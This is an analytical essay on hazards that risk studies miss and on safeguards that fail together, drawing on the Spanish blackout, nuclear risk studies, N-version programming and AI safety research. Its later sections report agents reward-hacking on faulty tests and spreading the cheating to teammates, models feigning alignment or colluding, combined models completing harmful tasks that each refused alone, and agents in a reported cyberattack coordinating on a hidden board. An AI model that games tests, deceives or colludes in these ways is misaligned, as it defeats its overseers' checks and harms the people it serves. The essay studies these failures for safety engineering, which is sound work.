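At 12:03 the flow of power began to oscillate, probably because a solar plant's controls had malfunctioned. A second oscillation, of a well-known kind that involves the whole European grid, followed at 12:19. Operators reconnected lines and reduced exports, as their protocol required, and the oscillations died down. But the lines now carried less power, so the voltage rose. The operators had also switched off some *shunt reactors*, devices that absorb reactive power, because the oscillations had pulled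 the voltage down. They had to switch the reactors back on by hand.

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the timing of what followed. From 12:32, large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Because these plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, they now absorbed less, and the voltage rose further. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada shut itself off, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation. Plants producing 727 megawatts disconnected 19 seconds later, and another 928 megawatts of generation disconnected within the next two seconds. Each loss raised the voltage further, which made the next loss more likely. By 12:33:24 Spain and Portugal had lost their last link to the rest of Europe.

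Automatic systems cut off customers to balance the lost generation, as designed. That is the right response to a shortage of power, but Bialek points out that it also reduced the load on the lines and raised the voltage again.

### Requirements met, broken and missing

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a summary of the findings, names no single cause. The table sorts some of the relevant requirements using that summary and the accounts in Power Magazine and Power Peak Digest.

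| What the grid needed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ability to survive the loss of any one element | Met in the plans |
| Automatic disconnection of customers when frequency falls | Met |
| Conventional plants within their reactive power targets at least 75 per cent of the time | Some plants fell short |
| Generators that stay connected up to the required voltage | Some disconnected too early |
| Conventional plants that react quickly to voltage changes | No detailed requirement |
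| Wind and solar plants that adjust reactive power to the voltage | Not required at the time |
| A defence plan against a fast rise in voltage | None |

Accounts of the blackout differ over which rows matter most. Red Eléctrica (2025) stresses the broken rules and says its daily calculations always assumed that generators complied. A review by the research institute EPRI notes that unusually few large generators capable of controlling voltage were running. The Spanish government found that one of the ten plants scheduled to control voltage dropped out the day before and that nobody replaced it, Strategic Energy reports. In April 2026 Spain's regulator opened proceedings against both the operator and power companies, according to Bialek.

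Both explanations may be right. The panel's simulations showed that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the collapse, and either better compliance or more plants might have provided that capacity. But even if everyone had followed the existing rules, the grid would have had no defence plan for this kind of failure. And an N-1 calculation that assumes every generator follows the rules can't show what happens when several don't.

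Even the official scale for classifying grid incidents didn't register the overvoltage in Spain. According to the panel's explanation, reprinted on the blog gruizlegal (2026), the voltage was more than 10 per cent above normal for 16 seconds, but the scale counts only violations that last more than 30 seconds. The earlier oscillations didn't meet any of its criteria either. Anyone who counted only reportable events would have noticed nothing unusual before the first power plants disconnected.

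### Independent lists

One way to estimate how many hazards are missing is to have two teams list them separately and compare the results. Ecologists do something similar to count fish. If one team finds a hazards, the other finds b, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N = ab / m

Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. Together they have found 46, and the estimated total is 50, so about four are missing.

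The formula assumes that the two teams find hazards independently. But engineers with the same training tend to notice and overlook the same hazards, so the estimate is usually too low. If both teams list the same 30 hazards, the formula gives a total of 30, however many hazards they both missed. It also counts every hazard equally, though one of the four missing hazards could account for most of the risk.

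A small overlap is more informative than a large one. If the two lists had only five hazards in common, the estimated total would be 240, and neither list would be enough to certify the system. The comparison is more useful when the lists come from teams with different backgrounds, such as operators and outside attackers.

### Near misses

Lewis and colleagues used near misses to estimate how much WASH-1400 might have left out. If an unlisted type of accident were likely, some reactors should already have gone through its early stages without the core melting. The reviewers knew of no such event, except perhaps Browns Ferry. Some of them concluded that unlisted accidents might multiply the total risk by a small factor, but not by ten or more. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that any calculation could justify such confidence for a machine this complex.

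The strength of this argument depends on how many near misses a hazard produces for each serious accident. Suppose an unlisted type of accident melts a core once every 2,000 reactor-years, but does so only once for every 100 times it begins. Engineers should then expect about 15 near misses in 300 reactor-years, and would almost certainly see some. If it melted a core one time in ten instead, they should expect only 1.5 near misses, and would have a 22 per cent chance of seeing none. A huge tsunami may cause an accident without any earlier near misses.

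Somebody also has to recognise a near miss and tell the right people. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also shut off emergency cooling too soon. The reactor was at low power, and they found the problem in about 20 minutes. The lesson had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island 18 months later.

Spain had warnings too. At about 11:00 on the day of the blackout, two railway transformers near Zaragoza disconnected as the voltage rose. Red Eléctrica later called this a possible prelude. S&P Global reported that Spanish media had also pointed to an incident six days earlier. According to Power Magazine, the panel found the blackout's root causes remarkably similar to those of a 2024 incident in south-eastern Europe, although ENTSO-E called the blackout the first of its kind. The panel now recommends a routine check whenever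 a generator disconnects unexpectedly.

UCS's *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes how analysts can also use a risk model to score the seriousness of a near miss. In the small fault tree for emergency cooling, the chance of losing the water supply was 0.0011. If inspectors find that one of the two pumps has been broken for months, the chance during those months was 0.011, ten times higher. This helps inspectors decide what to fix first. But the score comes from the same tree, so a near miss involving something outside the tree may get no score at all.

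### The rate of new discoveries

If engineers are still finding new kinds of failure every week, they probably haven't found them all. Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked together as wartime codebreakers, developed a simple estimate for this kind of problem. The chance that the next incident will be of a kind nobody has seen before is roughly

n₁ / n

where n is the number of incidents so far and n₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. If a company has recorded 1,000 incidents and 20 kinds have occurred only once, about 2 per cent of future incidents should be of new kinds.

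This is one of the few methods that estimates the share of incidents that fall outside the listed kinds. But it doesn't measure harm, and a rare new kind of incident may be far worse than the familiar ones. The estimate is reliable only if future use resembles past use. Waymo's driverless cars, for example, had covered many millions of miles before their failures around stopped school buses became public. The result also depends on how people sort incidents, since a category as broad as "driving error" could cover every incident on the list.

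### A margin for the unknown

A regulator can also reserve part of the risk limit for hazards that nobody has listed. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, the regulator might require the listed hazards to total less than 1 in 50,000, which leaves four-fifths in reserve. The developer then has to reduce the risk from known hazards further, but a modest omission won't push the total over the limit. The size of the reserve is a guess unless there is a record of how much earlier studies missed. The nuclear record suggests allowing for an error well above a factor of five, but it comes from only a few accidents.

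A margin built into the machine can be more useful, because it may work whatever goes wrong. At Three Mile Island, the containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material, even though the accident did not unfold as the plant's designers had expected. Spain's grid had little margin of this kind. Its rules allowed up to 435 kilovolts on the main network, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. With the usual European limit of 420, the gap would have been at least 15 kilovolts. That might have left more time to respond to any fast rise in voltage, including one that nobody had foreseen.

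A physical margin protects only against hazards that must overcome it to cause harm. A reactor's containment building doesn't stop a leak from fuel stored outside it, and a bigger voltage margin doesn't protect against a cyberattack on the control room.

### Open-ended uses of AI

A nuclear plant stays in one place, does one job and changes slowly. Nearly every large release of radioactive material requires melted fuel, so engineers can work backwards from that event to find what could cause it. The harms a general-purpose AI model can contribute to, such as a fraud, a bad diagnosis or a deleted database, have no physical step in common. Customers can also connect the model to new tools after the developer has finished testing, and each tool can create hazards that were impossible without it.

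All four ways of estimating what is missing therefore work less well. Two teams of AI testers may both start from the harm categories in companies' usage policies, so a large overlap between their lists is weak evidence that the lists are complete. Near misses may go unnoticed because a chatbot's dangerous answer leaves no physical fault, such as a stuck valve, for an inspector to find. The rate of new discoveries can fall for months and then jump when a more capable model comes out or attackers find a new technique. Nobody has a long record to use in setting the size of a reserve.

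Developers can make the problem smaller by restricting how a system can be used, as the payment limits did for the refund agent. The agent's designers still missed the slow bank, but they had only one refund desk to check for hazards and could have found this one by watching the desk for a week. The developer of the underlying model would have to check every business that might use the model.

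## Do separate safeguards fail independently?

A developer who can't list every hazard can still add layers of protection, hoping that one will catch what another misses. This is called *defence in depth*, and its value depends on whether the layers fail on the same occasions. Dung and Mai (2025) calculate in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail at once one time in 10 billion if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if their failures always coincide.

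If two safeguards fail with probabilities p and q, the probability that both fail is

P(both) = pq + C

where C is the *covariance* of their failures. It is zero if the failures are independent, positive if they tend to coincide, and negative if each safeguard tends to work when the other fails. Separate tests give p and q but, as with the redundant pair of parts, only bounds on C.

### The beta-factor model

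In a *common-cause failure*, several parts fail from a single cause, as when the tsunami at Fukushima flooded most of the backup generators. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen trace the first guidance on modelling such failures to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

Engineers often use the *beta-factor model*, which assumes that a fraction β of each safeguard's failures comes from a cause that disables both, and that the rest are independent. For two safeguards with the same failure rate p,

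P(both) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If two safeguards each fail with probability p = 0.01, and only one failure in 20 has a shared cause (β = 0.05), the probability that both fail is 0.0005 + 0.0095², or about 0.0006. That is about six times the 0.0001 expected if they failed independently.

Adding a third safeguard of the same kind would barely help. If the shared cause disables all three, the chance that they all fail is still about 0.0005, compared with 0.000001 if they failed independently. Reducing β to 1 per cent, perhaps by giving the two existing safeguards separate power supplies, would lower the chance that both fail to about 0.0002. Engineers can estimate β for pumps and valves from records of past failures, but there are no such records for two new filters on a chatbot.

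### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software doesn't wear out, so two programs fail together only if their faults affect the same inputs. Some computer scientists hoped that programmers who worked separately would make different mistakes. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program without contacting each other, and a voting system runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. By the mid-1980s, Airbus was using two separately written programs to control the flaps and slats of its A310.

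In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and checked their answers against those of a heavily tested reference program.

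Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 130 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined involved programs from both universities, so they did not come from one teacher or one group of friends. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. Knight and Leveson didn't think any of the shared faults came from an unclear specification.

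Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the experiment measured a casual classroom process. They argued that the task was small and the testing inadequate, and that a more rigorous method would have removed most of the faults. They also said their own experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles, had produced different results.

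In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs failed less often than those in any of the Los Angeles experiments with published failure rates. The critics had not tested for independence. They had counted identical faults instead of joint failures, but different faults can also make programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson added that a NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, had studied 20 programs from four universities and reached the same conclusion as they had, in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

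The reply is convincing on independence, but the critics were right to think that voting could help. On average, a single program in the 1986 experiment failed 7 times in 10,000, while a majority vote of three programs failed 4 times in 100,000, so voting made failures about 18 times rarer. If the programs had failed independently, their individual rates suggest that voting would have made failures more than 600 times rarer. An engineer who assumed independence would have been right to add the extra versions but would have greatly overestimated how safe they were.

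### When some inputs are harder for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how such failures could arise without any contact between programmers. Imagine everyone who might write the program. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of them whose program would get it wrong. If we choose two programs at random from this population, the chance that both fail on a random input is the average of θ², which equals

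P(both) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. If some inputs are harder than others, separately written programs will on average fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose two programs never fail on 98 per cent of inputs and each fail half the time on the same remaining 2 per cent. Each program's failure rate is 0.01, as in the earlier example. But the chance that both fail together is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.005, which is 50 times the 0.0001 expected if they failed independently across all inputs. On any particular hard input, the programs still fail independently. They fail together more often overall because the same inputs are hard for both.

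Using invented but plausible figures for how hard each input is, Eckhardt and Lee calculated how many versions a voting system would need to fail less than once in a billion inputs. It needed five if the versions failed independently, but 17 if some inputs were harder than others. Adding versions can even make errors more likely. If 60 per cent of programmers would get a certain input wrong, a vote among more versions is more likely to get it wrong.

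The formula describes an average over pairs from one population. A particular pair from that population, or two safeguards that work in different ways, may do better. If the cases that are hard for one safeguard are easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the two safeguards fail together less often than independent ones would.

### Programs written by AI models

AI models can write dozens of versions of a program cheaply. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) used them to repeat the 1986 experiment with its original specification. Combinations of five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the entry test. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently.

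Most of the faulty programs went wrong on two of the specification's 15 conditions, which concern whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Programs in all three languages had this fault, so using different languages did not prevent it.

Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence that the method is useful. But one program accounts for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for single programs would be about 173, so much of the gain came from outvoting that program. The accepted programs from OpenAI's agent, Codex, never failed, so any one of them would have done better than the average group of three.

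That experiment covered a single task. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered 224 problems from programming contests. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages with three styles of prompt, and the researchers discarded any program that failed three basic tests. On ordinary tests, about 66 per cent of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. On extreme inputs, such as the largest a program had to accept, 72 per cent did.

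They also measured how much of its theoretical benefit voting delivered in practice. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for a single program to 0.90 when three programs voted and 0.91 when five did.

| Programs in the vote | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All from the same model | 27% | 24% |
| From at least two models | 44% | 44% |
| From the least correlated pair of models | 59% | 69% |

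Each percentage is the improvement from voting as a share of the improvement expected if failures were independent. Mixing models helped much more than mixing languages, and changing the prompt made little difference. But the most reliable pair of models scored 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 that its stronger model scored alone.

Programs that failed on different tests often had the same fault. On one problem, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most had the same flaw. They used overall quantities, such as a grid's dimensions, and ignored how the values were arranged.

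The study used contest problems, which are small and precisely specified, and did not include the largest models. Its calculation of expected joint failures also treats all tests of the same type as equally hard, so some of the excess joint failures may come from hard tests rather than from tendencies the models share. The cause matters to someone trying to build more varied models, but a certifier has to count the joint failures whatever their cause. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) similarly finds that AI-written versions of a program can improve reliability but still have correlated failures, and that the gain depends on the specification, the language and how the programs are generated.

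### Which alignment techniques fail together

AI developers also combine techniques for *alignment*, which means getting a model to behave as people intend. Dung and Mai examined seven techniques and seven conditions that might cause them to fail. The table covers five of the techniques and six of the conditions.

Human feedback trains a model towards the answers people rate highly. In AI feedback, another model does the rating. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor teaches a stronger model. In debate, two models argue before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept such as honesty. "Yes" means the condition could defeat the technique.

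| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model feigns good behaviour from early in training | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
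| Training on a narrow bad task spoils behaviour generally | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Good behaviour in training carries over in dangerous ways | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first three techniques need few extra resources and fit easily into current training methods, but the same conditions could make nearly all of them fail. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a model learns early on to fake good behaviour, and that all three techniques fail if it does. Using them together still leaves at least a 5 per cent risk of failure, however well they work otherwise. Debate and representation engineering share only the last failure condition in the table, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them.

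The paper describes its analysis as exploratory, and it rests on argument, not experiments. A "yes" in the table doesn't show how likely the condition is or how often the technique would fail under it, so nobody can calculate a covariance from the table. Some of the judgements are also inconsistent. For iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, the table rules out deception and collusion as threats, but the text warns of both. The analysis is useful for deciding what to research next, but it can't support a claim that a particular stack of techniques is safe enough.

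### People and AI as each other's checkers

A safeguard doesn't have to be very good to be worth adding if it fails on different cases from the existing safeguards. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) makes this argument against a laboratory safety benchmark whose creators judged AI models unsafe to deploy because none identified more than 70 per cent of hazards. People miss hazards when tired, absorbed in a task or used to cutting corners. An AI model doesn't get tired, so it may notice what they overlook.

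In one of Radpour's examples, a researcher spots 80 per cent of hazards and an AI assistant spots 70 per cent. Multiplying their miss rates, 0.2 and 0.3, gives 6 per cent of hazards missed by both, compared with 20 per cent for the researcher alone. This calculation assumes that their misses are independent. Without that assumption, the pair could miss anything from none of the hazards to 20 per cent.

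Even a 20 per cent miss rate is no worse than the researcher's alone, which is a good argument for adding the assistant if the researcher stays as careful as before and acts on the warnings. But suppose the researcher relies on the assistant and starts to miss 40 per cent of hazards, and the assistant misses 60 per cent of those. Together they miss 24 per cent, more than the researcher used to miss alone.

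Radpour acknowledges the danger of over-reliance and cites clinical research in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 per cent. That is better evidence than the multiplication because it measures the results of people working with AI, but it doesn't show that the same gain would occur in a laboratory.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that whether two checkers are independent depends on how they work together. A human reviewer who sees the AI's verdict first may adopt its assumptions. In one experiment that Ghanem cites, people with an AI coding assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. Ghanem recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. He also notes that two legally and financially separate companies can use the same AI model, so an outside reviewer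 may share the developer's blind spots.

Conventional software can differ more dependably from a language model. A program that checks for memory errors, for example, does not learn from the same text as the model. But such checks cover only the faults that someone specified.

### Counting joint failures

To find out how often two safeguards fail together, testers have to run both on the same cases and record which cases defeat both. Ghanem proposes a simple ratio for an AI model that writes code and another that reviews it:

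ρ = reviewer's miss rate on the writer's own flaws / reviewer's miss rate on flaws from elsewhere

Suppose the reviewer misses 30 per cent of the writer's flaws but only 10 per cent of comparable flaws that other people planted. The ratio of these rates, ρ, is 3, so three times as many flaws get through as independence predicts. A ratio of 1 suggests independence. Ghanem recommends measuring ρ separately for each kind of flaw, and again whenever either model changes. He has not yet tested the method, and its results depend on how well the planted flaws represent those that arise in use.

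Measuring how often two safeguards fail together usually takes many more cases than testing either one alone, because joint failures are usually much rarer. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 300 cases without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that one safeguard fails less than once in 100 cases. To show directly, with the same confidence, that two such safeguards fail together less than once in 10,000 cases, the tester needs about 30,000 cases without a joint failure.

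Telling independence apart from the beta-factor example takes almost as many cases. In 20,000 cases, the tester should expect two joint failures if the safeguards fail independently and 12 if 5 per cent of failures have a shared cause. If the tester infers a shared cause from six or more joint failures, the chance of a wrong conclusion is about 2 per cent in either situation. With only 2,000 cases, the expected counts are 0.2 and 1.2. The most likely result under independence is then no joint failures, which would also occur about 30 per cent of the time with the shared cause.

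Testers can save work by running the second safeguard only on cases that get past the first. Of 20,000 cases, about 200 would get past the first safeguard. The second should miss about two of those if the failures are independent, or about 12 in the beta-factor example. This helps when the second safeguard is an expensive human reviewer. But the test cases must resemble those the system handles in use, and an attacker will look for inputs that defeat both safeguards.

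For the strictest limits on failure rates, no feasible test is large enough to show that safeguards fail independently. Two independent safeguards that each fail about once in 30,000 cases would fail together roughly once in a billion. Confirming each safeguard's rate would take about 100,000 cases, but confirming the joint rate would take 3 billion. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. They also find the other arguments for independence too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

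## Do safe parts stay safe when joined?

A system can cause harm even if none of its safeguards fails, because its parts may be able to do together what none could do alone. Suppose a hospital has one AI agent that can read patients' records but can't send anything outside the hospital, and another that can email anyone but can't open the records. Neither agent can leak a record by itself, but together they can if the first can pass messages to the second.

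Both agents are working as designed, like the anti-theft devices on the ferry, so making them more reliable wouldn't prevent the leak. Testing each agent separately will miss it unless someone also asks what the two can do together. For some properties, though, computer scientists have proved that checking the parts is enough.

### A proof with three capabilities

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives the smallest possible example of the problem. There are three capabilities, A, B and C. C is forbidden, and the only rule is that anyone who has both A and B can obtain C. If reach(S) means everything that agents starting with the capabilities in S can eventually obtain, then

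reach({A}) = {A}

reach({B}) = {B}

reach({A, B}) = {A, B, C}

An agent with only A is safe, and so is an agent with only B, because the rule never applies to either. Together they have both capabilities, so they can obtain C. This proves that two safe sets of capabilities can have an unsafe union.

The problem arises because C requires two other capabilities together. If every capability required only one other, the pair could reach only what one member or the other could already reach alone, and separate checks would be enough. In a fault tree, C would sit above an AND gate, but the events below the gate would be abilities instead of failures.

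Spera made the proof simple on purpose and acknowledges that the pattern is old. Security researchers, for example, have long known that attackers can combine two harmless permissions into a harmful one. A tiny example is enough because the theorem is only that some safe sets have an unsafe union. It doesn't show that such combinations are common, or that nobody can check for them. An analyst who knows all the rules can quickly compute what a proposed team of agents could reach. Writing down all the rules is harder, which is the problem of coverage again.

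Better component design can prevent the failure, because no combination of components can obtain C if none of them has A. Spera therefore goes too far in writing that better design cannot fix it. But leaving out A may mean losing a useful ability, such as reading patients' records in a hospital.

To see how often real tasks have joint requirements, Spera examined 900 records of tasks that need several software tools, drawn from two public collections. In 42.6 per cent of them, at least one step needed two or more other things at once (47.4 per cent in one collection and 36.5 per cent in the other). These percentages do not measure danger, because a joint requirement can be harmless. In Spera's example of planning a trip to Paris, an agent needs both a price and a visa check before it can book a flight. Spera used an automatic rule to identify the joint requirements in the larger collection,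 and had not yet repeated the analysis on two further collections.

### Combining models and combining updates

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found a similar pattern with models from different companies. Many harmful tasks can be split into a difficult part that is harmless by itself and an easy part that is harmful. A capable model with strict refusals will do the first, and a weaker model with few refusals can do the second. On one set of tasks, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43 per cent of the time, while neither managed more than about 3 per cent alone. Another AI model graded the results, and both models are long out of date, so the size of the gap matters more than the exact figures.

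The stronger model was safe because it refused and the weaker one because it lacked the ability, but the pair had both the ability and the willingness. A developer can't discover this by testing only its own model, and whether a combination is safe may change whenever another company releases a model. A claim that nobody can misuse a model therefore depends on an assumption about every other model its users can get. Jones and colleagues recommend that developers keep testing combinations as long as a model is in use.

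The parts can also belong to one product. Some agents now revise their own scaffold as they work, by saving memories, rewriting their instructions or adding tools. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when developers check each change separately. In its simplest example, one change lets Bob use any bank account the agent knows about, and another adds an account to the agent's memory. Either change is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the account.

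For each pair of changes and each request, the researchers ran the agent with neither change, with each change alone and with both. They counted a case as eligible only if the agent was safe in the first three runs and still did its job with either change alone. They also tested triples, and counted a failure only if the agent had been safe with each change alone and with each pair.

| Test environment | Eligible pairs | Unsafe together | Eligible triples | Unsafe together |
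|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | Too few | – |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

Nobody had designed the changes to cause harm. But the experiment used only one model, and the AgentDojo cases are all variants of a single banking request with only 11 changes among them, so the 22 failures may come from a few underlying conflicts. Zhang and colleagues say they were not trying to estimate how common such failures are in products. The study does show that these failures occur and that checking every pair can miss some.

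Checking every combination soon takes a lot of work. If an agent has ten versions each of its memory, instructions and tools, there are 1,300 ways to combine versions of at least two kinds, and each new version adds 120 more. Developers could instead test the whole agent after every change, but this covers only the combinations that the test requests activate. One such method missed six of the 22 AgentDojo failures. The researchers' own monitor predicts which versions might interact and checks those combinations just before the agent acts. It left two failures and had to check about a third of the agent's actions. Testing the whole system is therefore not enough either, and some checking has to continue while the agent is in use.

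### Agents that cheat when others do

Agents can also behave differently around other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test and told agents to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified. When the agents worked alone, 7 per cent of them cheated.

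Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's code, which an automatic check labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. The agents' model and the rule against cheating were the same throughout, so a score from agents working alone would have been a very poor predictor of how the team behaved.

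Rejecting a cheat did not stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. The record may have shown those agents how to cheat as well as giving them a sense of what was allowed. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the code of six neighbours, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating to 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without them. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated, so the spread also depends on the task.

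Most of the 20,111 agents in Vaid's 17 experiments ran on one OpenAI model. An accepted cheat also raised cheating in the other OpenAI models and in two small open models, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This difference between companies may not hold, because an earlier study Vaid cites found more copying in an older Claude model than in an OpenAI one. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

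Larger teams are more likely to include an agent that cheats. If 16 agents each cheat 7 per cent of the time, independently, there is a 69 per cent chance that at least one will. If the automatic check then accepts that agent's work, most of the others may start cheating too.

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes a similar pattern in a real cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on another AI company, Hugging Face. Some of the agents reasoned that they should continue because others were doing it. But Anderson says that agents probably found the group's hidden message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments are therefore stronger evidence that agents which behave well alone can behave badly together.

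### A contract between two components

Vaid's agents mostly followed the rule as long as they had not seen a teammate cheat. Engineers can state a condition like this in a *contract*, which sets out what a component guarantees if its surroundings meet certain assumptions. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a policy service that tells a refund agent how much it may pay. The online shop could write these two contracts:

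| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Policy service | The order records are correct, and it has a report of every earlier refund | Its limit is never more than the price minus earlier refunds |
| Refund agent | The limit is correct | It pays no more than the limit, and reports the payment before asking for another limit |

Suppose a customer paid £40 for a vase. The service sets a refund limit of £40, and the agent refunds £25 and reports it. The service then sets the next limit at £15, so the customer can never get back more than £40. Engineers can show this without testing the two components together. They check each component against its own contract, then check that every assumption in those contracts is either true of the shop or guaranteed by the other component.

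The two contracts are circular. The service sets correct limits if the agent reports its payments, and the agent acts correctly if the limits are correct. Both statements would still be true if neither component worked properly, so they don't prove that either one does.

The order of events solves the problem because each guarantee depends only on earlier ones. Before the first refund there is nothing to report, so the first limit is correct. The agent therefore pays no more than that limit and reports the payment, which makes the second limit correct, and so on. If the agent could ask for a new limit before reporting its last payment, it could pay £40 twice and the proof would fail.

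*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately uses circular contracts, in which each agent relies on all the others to meet their obligations. This is often necessary when agents share a task. Suppose, though, that every agent in a team is honest only if its teammates are. That condition holds if everyone is honest, but also if everyone cheats. A proof that the team is honest therefore needs a starting point, like the shop's first refund, and must show that honesty continues from there.

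A contract also doesn't cover actions that bypass it. When the bank was slow, the shop's employee paid a second refund without asking the policy service. Both components could have kept their contracts while the shop lost money. Similarly, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) notes that a recorded payment may be within an agent's budget even though the seller has also charged an unrecorded fee.

### Privacy losses that add up

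Privacy researchers faced this problem early, because statistics that are harmless alone can reveal a secret when combined. In *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, Steinke (2022) imagines an employer who receives regular counts of how many staff are getting prenatal care. No single count identifies anyone, but if the count rises on the day a new employee starts, the employer can guess that the new employee is getting prenatal care.

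*Differential privacy* deals with this by adding random noise to each answer. An analysis has a privacy loss of at most ε if, for any result y and any two sets of data that differ in one person's record,

P(y | first data set) ≤ e^ε × P(y | second data set)

With a loss of 0.1, one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.11. The employer therefore learns very little about that person from one noisy count.

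Now suppose the employer receives ten such counts, each with its own independent noise. The probability of a particular set of ten results is the product of the ten separate probabilities. One person's data can change each of those by a factor of at most e^0.1, so it can change the product by at most

e^0.1 × e^0.1 × … × e^0.1 = e^(10 × 0.1) = e^1

The total privacy loss is therefore at most 1.0, the sum of the ten losses. Steinke shows that this limit can't be lowered in general, because some sets of results reach it. In his example, this happens only when all ten noise values are positive, a 1 in 1,024 chance. Analysts can often prove a lower limit if they accept a small chance that the loss will exceed it.

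The proof multiplies independent probabilities, as Lusser's law does for machine parts. A privacy engineer can make the noise independent by drawing it separately for each answer, while an engineer with two pumps has to find out whether they fail independently. The result also holds whatever questions the other analyses cover, so nobody has to search for dangerous combinations.

But the losses still add up to as much as 10 for a hundred analyses at 0.1 each. At 10, one person's data could change the probability of a result by a factor of about 22,000, which is almost no protection, so someone has to enforce a limit on the total. Teaching slides from OpenDP, a project that develops privacy software, describe a filter that subtracts each analysis's loss from a privacy budget and blocks any analysis that would exceed what remains. The filter can't account for an exact count that someone publishes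 without going through the filter. NIST, the US standards agency, also warns of common pitfalls in turning the mathematics into software.

### Two secure systems that leak when connected

A security property called *noninterference* seems just as suitable for combining parts. It requires that secret inputs have no effect on what a user without clearance can see. The original definition covers only systems whose outputs are fully determined by their inputs. For systems that also behave randomly, researchers proposed a more general version, which requires that nobody can use the public outputs to rule out any sequence of secret inputs.

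Daryl McCullough showed that two systems can each have this more general property but lose it when connected. He discussed the problem in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988). *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (1996), a later report he wrote with Brackin, Foley and others, works through an example.

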